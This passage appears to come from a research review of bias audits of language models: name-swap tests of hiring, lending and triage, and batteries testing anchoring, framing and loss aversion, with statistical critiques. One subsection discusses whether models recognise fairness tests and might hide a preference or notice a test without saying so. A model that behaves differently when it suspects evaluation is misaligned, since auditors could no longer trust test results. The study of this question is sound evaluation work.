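JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where P and Q are the model's answer probabilities before and after the edit, M is their average, and KL(P‖M) is the average under P of log₂(P/M). The JSD is 0 when the edit changes nothing and 1 when P and Q have no answers in common. For the earlier example of a fall in the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%, the JSD is about 0.02. A consistent change of that size is easy to detect over many cases.

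The divergence had more statistical power than the flip rate in a test on 1,724 biographies of professors and nurses. Qwen3-8B's response to gender swaps differed significantly from its response to paraphrases when measured by divergence (p ≈ 0.00002), but not when measured by flip rate (p = 0.09).

Neither measure shows which group benefits. Suppose a race edit changes 100 of 1,000 loan decisions, all from "no" to "yes", while a paraphrase changes 50 from "no" to "yes" and 50 from "yes" to "no". Both edits have a flip rate of 10%, but only the race edit changes how many people get loans.

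Yang and colleagues' study included DiscrimEval, a benchmark of 70 decisions about people's lives. When the person was Black instead of White, the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" rose by 1.00 on average, enough to move a probability from 50% to 73%. The study found that none of 14 changes of race, gender or age had a larger effect than paraphrasing, but it used only tests that ignore which group benefits. If each paraphrase moved the log-odds by 1 in a random direction, the average shift over 70 scenarios would usually be within 0.24 of zero. A consistent shift of 1.00 from changing race would then be clear evidence of different treatment, even though changing race and paraphrasing had equal divergence. Yang and colleagues don't report the average shift under paraphrasing, so it is unclear whether the race result reflects different treatment.

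They did test direction in the biographies. The fall of about 0.5 in Qwen3-32B's log-odds of "professor" also appeared in Qwen3-8B, whichever placebo edit they used for comparison. This is the clearest bias in their study.

Gao and colleagues also measured which race the models favoured. They gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications to real job postings, with the applications in each pair differing only in whether the name was distinctively Black or White. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, made different decisions in 1,396 pairs (5.8%), favouring the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443. If the name had only changed decisions at random, the model would almost always have favoured the White name in between about 660 and 735 of those pairs. The gap in callback rates was 2.12 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points in a large field experiment on American employers.

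Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and none significantly favoured White names. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or gender. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' training against bias overcorrected at first and then improved. That is plausible, but one model from 2023 is weak evidence of how models of that generation behaved.

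The study has no placebo in which both names come from the same group. It drew names from long lists, so one unusual name can't explain the result. But Black and White names may also differ in the social class they suggest.

A test of direction can still miss differences that leave the average unchanged. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly a million résumé summaries written by four models. The facts in the summaries stayed largely the same when the name changed, but the evaluative language varied slightly, mostly at the extremes. If two groups' summaries earn the same average score but have standard deviations of 1.2 and 1, an employer who interviews only people more than 2 points above the average will interview 4.8% of the first group and 2.3% of the second.

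### The same applications in three formats

Audits of this kind often contradict each other, and the format of the question is one possible reason. Martin Lukk's benchmark on charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of those applicants when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage.

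The researchers sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Each domain had 12 applications, and each application appeared under 40 names signalling race and gender. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes/no decisions, and ranked groups of four with ties allowed. The main evidence comes from rankings in which the four applications differed in quality. For these, the researchers rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position.

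None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. Vohra and Ravikiran provide three measures of what the study could have detected, because the result means little without one.

Equivalence tests show whether the data rule out an effect of a given size. In hiring, Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher than White names, about half the 0.090 points in the aid study. In all three domains, the data rule out an advantage as large as the aid study's, though only narrowly in hiring, where the upper bound was 0.084. A smaller advantage is still possible. In lending it was 0.045 points, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.074. If there were no real differences, at least one of 36 independent tests would produce a result this strong by chance a little less than one time in ten.

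The published ranking penalty was 0.067 positions, for Asian applicants. After the researchers added 12,000 ranked applications, the hiring data ruled out a difference of more than 0.052 positions between Black and White names. This is an imperfect comparison because the two figures concern different groups. The study could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so a penalty of the published size could exist in either setting.

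Planting disparities of known size in the triage rankings tests whether the analysis can recover them. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It could not reliably distinguish planted disparities of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero, and the published penalty is in that range.

A replication used the original aid requests with the five new models. Both effects went in the same direction as in the original study, but neither was significant. The reversal might therefore depend on something in the aid requests. It might also depend on the original study's strict ranking, which allowed no ties, because forced choices can exaggerate weak preferences.

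Vohra and Ravikiran also caught their own error. When they reworded the instructions, Black names seemed to lose 0.32 rating points. But the schedule for this part of the study had put Black names on weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those given White names. When the researchers compared the same applications under both wordings, the effect of rewording on the racial gap was −0.01. Unequal mixes of cases had caused the same problem at Berkeley, but here it arose even though the researchers controlled every application.

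Being listed first improved an application's rank by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049. The difference between the two effects was not significant, so the evidence supports the word "rival" in the paper's subtitle but doesn't show that order matters more than demographics.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, reached a similar result in medicine. They varied the patient's race and sex in pain cases, including 50 from Q-Pain, and tested 17 models in 24 configurations. Each comparison used the same random seed for both patients, which reduces differences due to sampling. None of the 1,386 comparisons in this larger study was significant after correction, and the data ruled out differences of more than one point on the 0–10 pain severity scale.

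The results for opioids were much less precise. The smaller of the two studies could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points between groups in how often patients received a strong opioid, which would be a serious disparity. The choice of model clearly made a difference, because the same White male patients received the high dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration.

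All these results also depend on how the prompt signals race. Young and Matthews cite a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group, such as a name or an explicit label, changed the size and even the direction of the measured bias. An audit that uses only names can't rule out bias in response to dialect.

### Do models notice that it is a test?

A model's bias might not show up in an audit if the model recognises that it is being tested. To check for this recognition, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model the request it had been given earlier and asked what the request was for. In one version, the model chose from a list of purposes that included testing for fairness. In the other, it answered in its own words, and a keyword rule sorted the answers.

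| Four applications in the request | Chose "fairness test" from the list | Described a fairness test unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Identical, with names from four races | 100% | 89% |
| Identical, with different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% |
| Different quality, with names from four races | 70% | 2% |
| Different quality, with names from one group (placebo) | 74% | 5% |

The models chose "fairness test" from the list slightly more often for the placebo requests, which contained no racial contrast, so offering the option evidently prompted the answer. If the researchers had used only the list, without the placebo, the 70% would have suggested that models usually recognize a disguised audit. The unprompted rates of 2% and 5% suggest that the disguise worked, although a model may notice a test and not mention it.

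The models also tied every set of identical applications, as they did when only a hobby differed. An unbiased agent would tie identical applications whether or not it suspected a test, so these ties needn't be an effort to seem fair, and they can't show whether a model is hiding a preference.

### Stereotypes in models that pass other tests

The best-known evidence that bias persists beneath fair answers comes from Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. GPT-4 did well on standard bias tests. When a question about two people lacked the information to answer it, for example, GPT-4 chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. The researchers then gave eight models from 2023 and 2024 lists of words and asked them to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each word. In the test of gender and careers, the score is

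share of Julia's words that concern home + share of Ben's words that concern work − 1

An agent that picked names at random would average zero, so zero is a fair baseline for the direction of the bias. On average, the models showed significant stereotypes in 19 of 21 tests.

The size of the score is less informative, because the prompt has no option for "neither" and so a slight association can produce the maximum score of 1. GPT-4, for example, matched all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black". No base rate could make those matches factually correct, but "white" and "black" also have meanings unrelated to people. The bias was smaller when Bai and colleagues used African and European surnames instead. A matched control could ask about black and white paint.

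To test decisions, Bai and colleagues then had a model write short profiles of two people and assign each a role, such as leading a workshop on weddings or one on management. The assignments followed stereotypes more than half the time in 19 of 21 categories. GPT-4's decisions tended to be more biased when its word associations were stronger. However, the researchers put both tasks in one prompt for this analysis, so GPT-4 may have made its decision consistent with the list it had just written.

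Some of the bias remained when GPT-4 considered one person at a time. Its average yes-to-no ratio for assigning someone an unfavourable role was 0.85 for members of marginalised groups and 0.59 for other people. A forced comparison can't explain that difference, though yes/no answers can still exaggerate a weak leaning.

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test on newer models, using 15 of the stereotypes.

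| Model family | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude scores come from one model, Opus 4.1, with reasoning on and off. The GPT scores come from two different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of that drop. Reasoning did not reduce associations with neutral words that usually appear in good or bad contexts, such as "restore" and "cause". This may be because the models recognise a social stereotype and balance their answers in response, which would lower the score without removing the association.

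*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) also found wider demographic differences in models' internal representations than in their answers. Separate tests are needed to show whether such associations affect decisions, and the results vary. *Once Upon a Team* (2026) found that pronouns and country influenced which tasks models gave to members of a software team. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) gave people and models the same survey experiments and found that the models' biases were often weaker than people's and differed in direction from model to model.

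### Bias about groups that do not exist

All these tests involve real groups, so a model's choices could reflect accurate differences it has learned between them. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, ruled out that explanation by inventing groups with no underlying differences. As the models assigned members of these groups to tasks and saw the results, they began to give different groups different work. Their assignments were less fair than those of human participants, and newer and larger models did worse.

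An unbiased agent could do the same. Suppose every worker succeeds 90% of the time, and an agent initially considers every success rate equally likely for each group. It always picks the group with the higher estimated rate, and stays with its last choice if the estimates are equal. Suppose its first worker comes from group A. If that worker succeeds, the agent's estimate for A rises from 50% to 67% while its estimate for B stays at 50%, so it picks A again. Before the first worker's result is known, the chance that the agent will never try anyone from B is 8/9, or about 89%.

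This agent has no prejudice against group B and loses nothing by ignoring it, because the groups are equally good. Zero separation between groups is therefore the wrong baseline for judging whether the models reason badly. A planner who cared about later decisions would explore more, and Wu and colleagues found that rewarding exploration reliably made the models' assignments more equal. But it makes little difference to workers in group B whether prejudice or too little exploration keeps them out of the job.

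### When accurate base rates are unfair

Suppose job performance averages 70 in group A and 60 in group B, with a standard deviation of 10 in each. An interview measures each applicant's performance with a random error that also has a standard deviation of 10. The shrinkage formula then puts the best estimate for an applicant halfway between the interview score and the group average. If one applicant from each group scores 80, the estimates are 75 for A and 70 for B.

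A name-swap audit would record a gap of 5 points, although the agent has made no mistake. People in group B who score 80 do average 70 on the job. An agent that ignored group membership would have an average squared error of about 56 instead of 50, if the groups are equally large. Economists call using group averages this way statistical discrimination. Under a rational null that includes those averages, the 5-point gap would count as unbiased.

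There are good reasons to use such a null in some audits, for example in tests of diagnosis where a disease is more common in one sex. Li and colleagues make a similar argument about simulations. If women do evacuate more often than men, a model used to plan for floods should reproduce the difference. The null also helps identify the remedy. A model that wrongly estimates a 20-point difference between group averages needs better information, whereas one with accurate estimates will keep producing a gap until someone changes how it makes decisions.

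In hiring, however, the usual norm is equal treatment, and an accurate estimate isn't enough to meet it. An applicant from B who would perform at 80 gets a lower estimate because of how other people in B perform. Gao and colleagues apply this norm when they object to models that favour Black names as well as to the one that favoured White names. The law can also require equal treatment. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that Los Angeles could not make female employees pay more into a pension fund than men, although women live longer on average. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

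A base-rate null may also use the wrong base rate. Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores, in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. A model that accurately predicted prescriptions would recommend opioids less often for women and pass a test based on those rates. But the relevant base rate is the share of patients who need the drug, and prescriptions are a poor measure of that if doctors undertreat women. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) also warns that real-world distributions may reflect existing inequality.

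The base rate also has to be the rate among people with the same file. Two groups may differ on average because they differ in education, but a résumé already states the applicant's education. If the groups perform equally once education is known, a rational agent should ignore the name. If an employer has never hired anyone from group B, as in the example with invented groups, its records contain no evidence about how people from group B would perform.

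The two norms conflict less when information about the individual is better. If the interview error had a standard deviation of 5 instead of 10, the gap between the two applicants would shrink from 5 points to 2, and ignoring the group would raise the average squared error only from 20 to about 21. This suggests testing whether a model is using a group as a substitute for missing facts by supplying the facts and checking whether the gap closes. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* found that stating a person's occupation generally reduced the demographic differences in models' answers, as it would for a rational agent. How much the differences should have shrunk depends on how much the occupation reveals.

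Where group averages are known, an audit can compare a model's estimates both with what accurate averages would imply and with equal treatment. If a model gave the two applicants estimates 8 points apart, 5 of those points would follow from accurate averages and 3 would be error. Under a norm of equal treatment, the applicant from group B could object to the full 8-point gap.

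## Anchoring, framing and other textbook biases

Tests for textbook biases such as anchoring and framing resemble name-swap audits, but they change a detail of the problem itself that psychologists consider irrelevant to the answer. Researchers now run these tests in batteries that cover many biases and models.

### How the batteries work

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, wrote a control prompt and a treatment prompt for each of 30 biases. For each pair, GPT-4o filled in the details for 200 management scenarios, five times per scenario, which made 30,000 tests. Some tests measure anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay close to a number mentioned beforehand. In one, a marketing manager chooses what percentage of a budget to spend on a social media promotion. In the treatment prompt, this choice comes after the question,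 "Do you intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?"

For most biases, the score for a test is

score = k(a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the numbers of the options chosen in the control and treatment versions, and k is +1 or −1, so that a positive score matches the human bias. With this formula, a move from option 1 to option 2 counts as 0.5, but a move from option 6 to option 7 counts as only 0.14.

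The 20 models, all from 2024 or earlier, had average bias scores of 0.41 for framing, 0.39 for anchoring and 0.33 for loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains). Malberg and colleagues also ran a program that picks options at random. Its scores averaged about zero, as they should, but its average *absolute* score was 0.54, versus 0.36 for the language models. By that measure the random program is more biased than all 20 models, so ranking models by absolute score partly ranks them by how erratic they are.

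*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models for eight biases and collected 2.8 million answers, without using control prompts. Its score is the share of answers that match the bias, which ranged from 17.8% for o4-mini to 57.3% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model. Larger models generally scored lower. The study does not report what random answers would score, which can be high. In one of its examples, people start laughing as you enter a room, and you have to say whether this is good, bad or neither. Both "good" and "bad" count as biased, so random answers would score 67%.

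### "In at least some models"

Malberg and colleagues report evidence of all 30 biases in at least some of the 20 models. As with tests of many groups, some of these findings could be false alarms. If 20 unbiased models each take an independent test at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Across 30 biases, chance alone would make about 19 appear in at least one model. If only shifts in the human direction count, each bias has a 40% chance of appearing in at least one model, and about 12 would. A bias that appears in four or more models is much better evidence, because chance alone would produce that less than 2% of the time.

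The tests are not independent, because the models learned from similar text and answer the same questions. This makes at least one false positive less likely, but one misleading question can produce the same false result in many models. Finding the same bias in 15 models is therefore weaker evidence than 15 independent findings would be.

Chance can't explain the larger scores in the 2024 battery. Each average covers up to 1,000 tests, and the random program's averages for the ten highest-scoring biases were all within 0.02 of zero. A flaw in a test's design is a more serious concern, because every version of the test would repeat it.

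The studies also differ in how they handle multiple testing. Malberg and colleagues' main results are average scores with no correction, and Knipper and colleagues report none for their tests of model size and reasoning. Kraishan used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Kraishan also treated the five questions for each bias as the independent observations, however many times the models answered them. The correction changed the conclusion only for escalation of commitment, the tendency to stick with a failing decision, whose p-value rose from about 0.049 to 0.197. Only anchoring and framing stayed significant.

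### The same questions with opposite signs

In a study of longer reasoning, Kraishan used 30 questions from Malberg and colleagues' battery and set limits on how many tokens the models could use to reason. Reasoning models were no less biased than similar models that didn't reason. Their average absolute score was 0.031 higher, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.16). But the limits did not always control how much the models reasoned. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens whether its limit was 1,024 or 8,192, and DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the lower limit in 79% of its calls.

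Anchoring averaged +0.163, in the same direction as the human bias, but framing averaged −0.336 and loss aversion −0.586, and both ran opposite to the human biases in all seven models. Kraishan suggests that training on human preferences may have pushed the models past neutrality.

The reversal may have a simpler explanation in how the scores are calculated. Malberg and colleagues' formula subtracts the treatment answer from the control answer, while Kraishan's subtracts them in the reverse order. If Kraishan used the battery's values of k unchanged, most of the signs would be reversed, and the negative framing score would be an ordinary framing effect like the one in the 2024 study. Anchoring might keep its sign, because Malberg and colleagues have a longer formula for tests that need a reference point. But Kraishan states that positive scores match the human direction, so the values of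 k may have been adjusted. Checking the published code could settle the question. Until then, the reversal is weak evidence about the models.

An unbiased agent can also get a nonzero score on the loss-aversion questions. The model chooses between a sure gain and a gamble, and the two versions of each question differ only in which option comes first. An agent with a firm preference for either option picks opposite ends of the scale in the two versions and gets an absolute score near 1, while an agent that always picks whichever option comes first scores 0. These five questions contribute at least 0.1 to the average absolute scores, which range from 0.24 to 0.30. A model will look more biased on them if reasoning makes its preference firmer.

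### When the detail is evidence

Kraishan assumes that the two versions of each question contain the same relevant information. This is doubtful for several tests in the battery.

- **Survivorship bias** (average score 0.41). The control prompt gives the share of good cases and the share of bad cases with some characteristic, both between 90% and 95%. The treatment prompt gives only the share of good cases. The model then rates how useful the characteristic is for telling good from bad. With both figures it is clearly almost useless. Without the second figure, the share of bad cases could be far lower, so a rational agent should give a higher rating.
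- **Illusion of control.** The model learns that an activity usually succeeds half the time and estimates its own chances. Some versions add that it is highly familiar with the activity. Any answer above 50% counts as bias, but familiarity is a good reason to expect better than average results.
- **Confirmation bias.** The model says how many arguments against its proposal are relevant, either while it is deciding or after it has decided. Fewer arguments may be relevant once the decision is final.

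Knipper and colleagues' examples have similar problems. In one, an electrician and a therapist are standing together, one in overalls and the other in dress clothes, and saying that the therapist is wearing the dress clothes counts as bias. Suppose electricians wear overalls half the time and therapists 2% of the time, and both otherwise wear dress clothes. The odds that the therapist is the one in dress clothes are then (0.5 × 0.98) to (0.5 × 0.02), or 49 to 1. The models gave the "biased" answer to about half of these questions.

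Another example is a choice between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. Choosing the second supposedly shows a framing bias, because 83% is less than the first surgeon's 89% survival rate. But patients can survive an operation that fails, so the first surgeon's success rate may be well below 89%.

Even a bare number can be informative, because someone who asks whether you will spend more than 87% presumably considers 87% plausible. Suppose a model's uncertainty about the right share has a standard deviation of 20 points, and it treats the number as a hint with an error of 40 points. By the shrinkage formula, the hint should get a weight of 20²/(20² + 40²), or 20%, so a model that would have answered 50% should move to about 57%. Kraishan's average shift of 16 points is harder to justify. If the anchors were typically 37 points from the model's own answer,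 as in this example, the hint would need a weight of 44%, so it would have to be almost as reliable as the model's own judgement.

The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie made the same argument about framing in 2006. People tend to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, so a listener can infer something about the glass from the choice of words. Suppose doctors quote the death rate for 60% of treatments that are worse than the usual one and for 40% of those that are better, and otherwise quote the survival rate. A patient who initially thinks a treatment is equally likely to be worse or better should put the chance that it is worse at 60% after hearing the death rate and at 40% after hearing the survival rate, even though the two figures are equivalent.

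Researchers can remove this information by making the detail openly random. In the classic anchoring experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people spin a wheel and then estimate how many African countries belonged to the United Nations. The estimates moved toward the number on the wheel, which plainly had nothing to do with Africa. Malberg and colleagues also varied their anchors, but their prompt doesn't state where the number came from. The LLM judges that lowered their scores after seeing a random "previous score" weren't told it was random either.

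A language model could draw the anchor with a random-number tool, so that it wouldn't have to rely on the researcher's claim that the number is random. In another condition, the researcher could attribute the same number to an expert. A rational agent would respond to the expert's number and ignore the random one. To test framing, the researcher could state in the prompt that a coin toss decided the wording, or give both the death rate and the survival rate and vary only their order.

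### Thorstad's three cases

In a blog post, *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that some alleged biases of language models are reasonable responses. The post is about a paper he has since revised. The revised paper, *Cognitive bias in large language models*, counts something as a bias in a model only if it would violate a genuine norm in a person, and examines three published claims about older models.

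The first claim concerns the Wason selection task, in which four cards show an ace, a king, a two and a seven. The player chooses which cards to turn over to test the rule "if a card has an ace on one side, it has a two on the other". Only an ace paired with something other than a two can break the rule, so the correct choice is the ace and the seven. Fewer than one person in ten chooses them. Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues found that the model Chinchilla chose correctly no more than about half the time, and often turned over the two.

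Thorstad relies on an analysis by Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater, in which the player wants to know whether aces and twos are related. Suppose an ace has a 10% chance of appearing and a two a 20% chance. The player thinks it equally likely that every ace has a two behind it and that a card's sides are unrelated. This uncertainty starts at 1 bit, and the value of turning a card is the expected reduction in it.

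| Card | Expected information |
|---|---|
| Ace | 0.61 bits |
| Two | 0.15 bits |
| Seven | 0.05 bits |
| King | 0.01 bits |

The "illogical" choice of the ace and the two is therefore the most informative. This result depends on aces and twos both being rare. If their chances were 50% and 60%, turning the seven would provide 0.31 bits of information and turning the two only 0.09. The result also depends on how the model interprets the question. If a user asks whether a rule has any exceptions, a model that turns the two instead of the seven has not done what the user wanted.

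Thorstad's second case is stronger. Ruixi Lin and Hwee Tou Ng trained GPT-3 to sort descriptions of drug pairs into five categories, including "no interaction". They then replaced the medical terms with "N/A" and argued that an unbiased model should choose each category 20% of the time. After training on the full dataset, GPT-3 chose "no interaction" 72% of the time, which they scored as a 52-point availability bias.

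But 85% of the pairs in the dataset had no interaction. An agent with no other information should give that category a probability of 85%, and if it always named the most likely category, it would answer "no interaction" every time. By that standard, GPT-3 relied on the base rate too little. Thorstad adds that the 20% norm depends on an arbitrary choice of labels. If the researchers had merged the four kinds of interaction into one category, the "unbiased" rate for "no interaction" would have been 50%.

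The third case is anchoring in code. Erik Jones and Jacob Steinhardt placed a tempting but wrong solution before each programming problem, and two code models became less accurate and often copied the wrong lines. Thorstad replies that the wrong solutions were relevant, since most contained the opening lines of the correct one, and that programmers rarely try to mislead a tool. Using the wrong solutions is a bias only if a model relies on them too much, which Jones and Steinhardt don't test.

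Some influence from the suggested code was reasonable, but probably not all of it. Each prompt described what the program should do and gave examples of correct inputs and outputs. A careful programmer would have checked the suggested code against the examples and rejected it. A version of the experiment that labelled the suggested code as faulty would measure how much influence remains without the presumption that the code is helpful.

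Thorstad doesn't try to excuse every bias. In the 2024 post, he accepts that there is good evidence that language models show framing effects on Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, in which people choose between two programmes described either by how many of 600 people they would save or by how many would die. He considers the effect undesirable. The revised paper concedes more generally that its strategies may not work for every alleged bias and that researchers have to examine each one separately.

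### Rational beliefs and human-like preferences

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) specified in advance that rational beliefs follow Bayes' rule and rational choices maximise expected utility, the average value of the outcomes to the person choosing. They gave classic psychology questions to 12 models from four families and classified each answer as rational, human-like or neither.

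| Questions | Older model | Newer small model | Newer large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs: rational answers out of 10 (Gemini) | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Preferences: human-like answers out of 6 (Claude) | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The models in the table are Gemini 1.0 Pro, 1.5 Flash and 1.5 Pro, and Claude 2, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus. Bini and colleagues conclude that as models improve, their beliefs become more rational while their preferences become more human-like. The evidence is stronger for beliefs than for preferences. If two Gemini models were equally likely to do better on any question where they differ, an 8 to 0 split would happen less than 1% of the time. The two Claude models could differ on as few as three preference questions, and under the same assumption a 3 to 0 split would happen a quarter of the time.

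These questions are also famous, so a model that has read about them may know the correct answers to the belief questions and what most people chose on the preference questions. Bini and colleagues also gave the models a less familiar task, forecasting the next values of a random series after seeing 40 of them. Smaller models expected each value to resemble the last more than it really did, while larger ones came close to the true pattern. It is hard to attribute the smaller models' error to the limited sample, because the standard statistical estimate from 40 values slightly underestimates this resemblance.

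These models are all at least two years old, but Filbry and colleagues' results with modern reasoning models suggest that the trend in beliefs has continued.

One of the preference questions shows how hard it is to prove that a choice is irrational. You receive $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. Separately, you receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Most people take the sure gain but gamble on the loss. In both cases, the sure option leaves them with $1,500 and the gamble leaves them with either $1,000 or $2,000. The gamble is worth $1,500 on average, so someone who cares only about the average is indifferent and can choose differently each time without violating expected utility, although Bini and colleagues call this pattern a clear violation.

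Changing both the sure gain and the sure loss to $490 would remove this excuse. Someone who still takes the sure gain prefers $1,490 to the gamble, and someone who still gambles on the loss prefers the gamble to $1,510. Anyone who does both is acting as if $1,490 were better than $1,510.

### Which biases are hardest to explain away

The biases in these batteries depend on different norms, and each norm leaves room for different excuses.

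| Norm | Examples | Possible excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Preference: choices should maximise expected utility | Loss aversion, risk-taking | The model has unusual but consistent tastes |
| Probability: beliefs should follow Bayes' rule | Representativeness, availability, over-extrapolation | The model has a different prior |
| Invariance: irrelevant details should not change the answer | Anchoring, framing | The detail is informative, or the answers are noisy |

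Violations of a preference norm are the easiest to explain without assuming bias. In one of Knipper and colleagues' examples, the choice is between 100 coins for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, and refusing it counts as bias. Yet someone who owns only 60 coins could reasonably refuse, because losing would leave them with 10. If their utility rises with the logarithm of their wealth, refusing maximises expected utility.

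Malberg and colleagues' loss-aversion test may penalise choosing the option with the higher average payoff. It offers a choice between a sure gain of a and a gamble with equal chances of winning λa and losing a, where λ is greater than 2. The gamble is worth (λ − 1)a/2 on average, which exceeds a only if λ is greater than 3. With a = $100 and λ = 2.5, the gamble is worth $75 on average, so an agent that takes the sure $100 would look loss-averse despite choosing the higher average payoff.

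Probability errors are harder to justify when every relevant figure is in the question, because a different prior can't explain the model's answer. When the base rates are missing, as with the electrician and the therapist, the "biased" answer may be the better one.

A consistent shift caused by a detail the model knows to be random is the hardest finding to explain as unbiased reasoning, provided the shift is larger than repeated runs or a placebo edit would produce. No prior or risk preference makes such a detail relevant. The $1,490 example is almost as hard to explain, since it assumes only that more money is better than less. Malberg and colleagues' anchoring prompt, which Kraishan also used, doesn't meet this standard, but it would come much closer with an added sentence saying that a random-number generator chose the 87.
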